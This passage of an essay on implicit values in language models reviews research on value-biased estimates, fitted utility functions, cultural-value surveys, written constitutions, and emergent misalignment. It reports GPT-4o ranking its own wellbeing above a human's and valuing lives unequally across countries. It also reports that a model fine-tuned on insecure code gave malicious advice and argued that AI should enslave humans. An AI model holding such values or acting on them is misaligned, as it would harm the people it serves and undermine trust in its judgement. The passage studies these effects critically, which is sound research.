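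Unlike a preference for the word "no", a preference for inaction could be a moral principle, though a disputed one. If both affect the answer, the model's behaviour on such questions fits no principle about floods. The conditionals that describe the model have to mention the phrasing of the question, as they had to mention metres and feet for the system that was sensitive to units.

### Answers that drift towards an ideal

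Even if the engineer asks a language model only for facts and leaves moral judgement to people, the model's view of what is good, or something that functions like one, may still affect its answers.

Psychologists have found that the first number people think of can fall between what people consider average and what they consider ideal. In one study, people put the average time a person spends watching television at 3.38 hours a day and the ideal at 1.63. Others, asked for the first number that came to mind, gave an average answer of 2.87. *Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 for a similar effect by comparing the model's average, ideal and first number for each of 36 topics. In 24 of them, the first number was on the ideal side of the average.

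This early result is weak because the model gave a first number close to 3 for most topics, including 3.7 for the calories a person consumes in a day. Any system that answered "about 3" to everything would fall on the same side of the average as the ideal whenever the average was above 3 and the ideal was below the average, as it was for most of these topics.

The published version, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), is much more careful. It covers 500 topics and simply asks, for example, how many hours of television a person watches in a day. After excluding topics where the question failed or where the average and the ideal were the same, Sivaprasad and colleagues found that 304 of GPT-4's 444 answers were on the ideal side of the average, compared with about 222 expected by chance.

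Even this can be explained more simply by a skewed average. A few people with dozens of parking tickets pull the average above the typical number, so a model that described a typical person would give a number below the average. When fewer is better, the ideal is also below the average.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem by using an invented hobby called "glubbing". The researchers gave GPT-4 the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, drawn from a symmetrical distribution around 45. In one version, they told the model that doctors recommend as much glubbing as possible, and they gave higher grades to longer hours. In another, they presented glubbing as bad and gave lower grades to longer hours. They then asked for the first number of hours that came to mind. The answers tended to be above the average when glubbing was good and below it when glubbing was bad. When they asked for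 the average instead, the model gave roughly the right figure in both versions.

So the model had the fact available and still gave an answer that leaned towards the norm. The prompt may have invited this, since it was full of medical advice and grades, and "the first number that comes to mind" isn't clearly a request for a fact. That objection has less force against a further test, in which GPT-4 played a doctor and estimated how many weeks it would be before patients with certain symptoms could leave. In 26 of 35 cases, its estimate differed from its own average in the direction of its ideal, which was usually the shorter time. A hospital that used these estimates to plan its beds would have too few.

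The effect doesn't come only from training on human feedback. The table shows the share of answers on the ideal side for Meta's Llama models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 73% | 78% |

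Only the first figure, 54%, is compatible with chance at the usual significance threshold. The models evidently pick up most of the tendency from human writing, and later training adds to it. The researchers say on their project page, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), that they have separated the possible origins only coarsely, and that prompts meant to remove the bias still leave some of it.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues that training models to follow instructions damages the mechanism by which they produce a single random answer. A model may describe a spread of values correctly and then fail to draw from it. Some of the shift in the tuned models, shown in the right-hand column, may therefore reflect a general failure to sample rather than a pull towards the good. This failure can't explain all of the shift, because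 the untuned models show it as well.

Here a norm affects the report of a fact, so none of this is a bridge principle. But it matters to anyone who wants a neutral forecast from a language model and plans to add the values afterwards. If the engineer asks how long operators take to respond to a flood alarm, the answer may lean towards how long they ought to take, and the town would then plan for a faster response than it gets. Asking for the whole distribution, or at least the average, seems safer than asking for a single number.

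### Whether a model's choices hang together

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) goes well beyond reporting a bias in one direction. It claims that large language models have coherent value systems that nobody designed. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". They repeated each comparison, swapped the order of the options and recorded how often the models chose each option.

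They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This closely resembles the formula for reward models, except that some outcomes can have more variable utilities than others. If two outcomes have variances of 0.5 and their averages differ by 1, the better one wins 84% of the time.

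The fit improved as models grew, and circular choices became rare. Tossing a coin for each comparison would produce a circle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the expected utility of their outcomes, including when they had to work out the probabilities themselves. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

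A system can make coherent choices without having values worth the name. One that always chose the longer description, for example, would never have circular preferences. The results about gambles and open questions are more impressive because description length wouldn't explain them. They suggest that the choices depend on what the descriptions mean.

Some of the fitted values are disturbing. To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

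U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives and a and b depend on the country. They calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Asked outright, the same model may answer that it doesn't prefer one country's people to another's.

This may not reflect the model's moral view. On a logarithmic curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100, so the next 90 people count for no more than the 9 before them. Hardly anyone would defend that as a principle for rescue services. The curve may fit the answers because the model, much like people, is not very sensitive to how many lives a large number in text stands for. The format also did not let the model answer that two outcomes were equally good. If it slightly favoured one country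 in every forced choice, the fitted utilities would convert that slight preference into an exchange rate.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, give a more general reason for caution. They examined studies that use survey questions to find out which culture's values a language model shares. Such studies assume that the results reflect the model rather than the survey's design, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably make the model answer as a member of that culture would. They found, however, that the measured values changed with the question format, agreement on some issues poorly predicted agreement on others, and prompting had erratic effects.

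The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Khan and colleagues studied cultural attitudes and varied the questions in many ways, while Mazeika and colleagues kept the form of the question fixed and averaged over the order of the options. Averaging can produce a stable result from unstable answers. Suppose a model prefers opening the gates in 90% of trials when that option comes first and in 50% when it comes second. The average is 70%, and a utility function can fit it very well. A model that always chose whichever option came first would average 50% and look indifferent.

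Averaging a model's answers is the right way to find out whether it has an overall tendency. But an operator who asks only once, in their own words, gets one of the unstable individual answers. The evidence therefore supports attributing an implicit principle to the model only in the sense that the principle fits its average behaviour under one way of asking.

Mazeika and colleagues also have some evidence for the second sense, representation. They trained simple linear functions, called probes, to predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity while it processed the description. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This shows that the activity contains information about utility, but not that the model uses that information to choose. Similarly, a thermometer on the dam's motor might predict when the gates will move without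 affecting them.

The test for the program that stored the number 20 was to change the number and see which recommendations changed with it. In the closest experiment in *Utility Engineering*, the researchers altered a model's utilities to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on US census data. The change reduced the model's political bias and carried over to new scenarios. This would be expected if many answers depended on something shared, but it doesn't identify what is shared or show that the probes had found it. The researchers also openly made a normative choice by using a citizens' assembly.

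### What a narrow lesson changes

If many of a model's answers share a common source, training on one narrow task could change its behavior on unrelated tasks. Jan Betley and colleagues reported such a change in 2025 after training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant, asked for help with a program, supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of such questions, it gave answers like these about a fifth of the time, while the original model never did.

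The researchers then kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples did not develop the wider misconduct. Since the code was equally insecure, the difference must lie in whether supplying it meant harming someone who had asked for help or doing what a teacher had requested.

This bears on the argument that a learner must favour some ways of generalising to new cases over others. The examples of insecure code fit both the rule "write flawed programs" and the rule "harm the people you deal with", and nothing in the data distinguished between them. The trained model followed something like the second rule in a fraction of its answers, though nobody had stated it and the examples concerned only code. This suggests that the model represents harmful conduct in some general way, because a system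 with a separate entry for every situation would have changed only how it wrote code.

The experiment shows that engineers at the dam couldn't work out what a model had learned from the flood records by checking only how it handled floods. It gives no reason to think that the tested model had adopted a definite principle, since most of its answers to the selected questions were still harmless, and a person who believed in harming everyone would be more consistent. It also doesn't show that good conduct generalises as readily from a few good examples.

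### Written principles

Developers can write down a model's principles instead of letting it pick them up from examples. Anthropic published one such method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A language model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles, then compares pairs of answers by the same principles. These comparisons replace some of the human comparisons used to train a reward model. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which contains rules for how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. It has also trained models to reason about the text of its safety rules before they answer.

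These documents contain explicit bridge principles, but the trained model doesn't apply them as premises in a deduction. The text influences training, which changes the network that produces the answers, so we have to observe whether the answers agree with the text. Asking the model is not enough, because the exchange rates for GPT-4o show that its reply to a direct question could satisfy a rule that all lives count equally while its choices between pairs of outcomes broke that rule.

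The documents also leave a great deal to interpretation, partly on purpose. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. For most other matters it relies on good judgement more than strict rules, and it doesn't adopt a particular theory of what makes an action right. Anthropic argues that rules often fail to anticipate situations, which is also the particularists' complaint about principles.

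In the dam example, a model trained on such a document would have to weigh the danger to the town against the farmer's rights over the fields. The engineer and the farmer could both quote the document in their favour. The weight the model gave each consideration would come from the rest of its training, including human writing, and would be implicit however long the document was.

Stricter rules would reduce the room for interpretation without removing it. The codes in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment had only three conditions each, and people still applied them more leniently than the words required. A rule that the gates must open if there is "a serious risk to the town" would need a threshold for "serious", and a model could learn one threshold from people who describe risks and another from people who give orders about them.

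The documents matter for the third sense of "implicit", in which the people who use a system are committed to a principle. A company that publishes a specification has publicly stated how its models ought to act, and others can hold it to that whether or not the models comply. If a model floods the fields without asking, the farmer can check the document's rules on other people's property and complain about either the model's violation or the rule itself, depending on whether the rule permitted the flooding.
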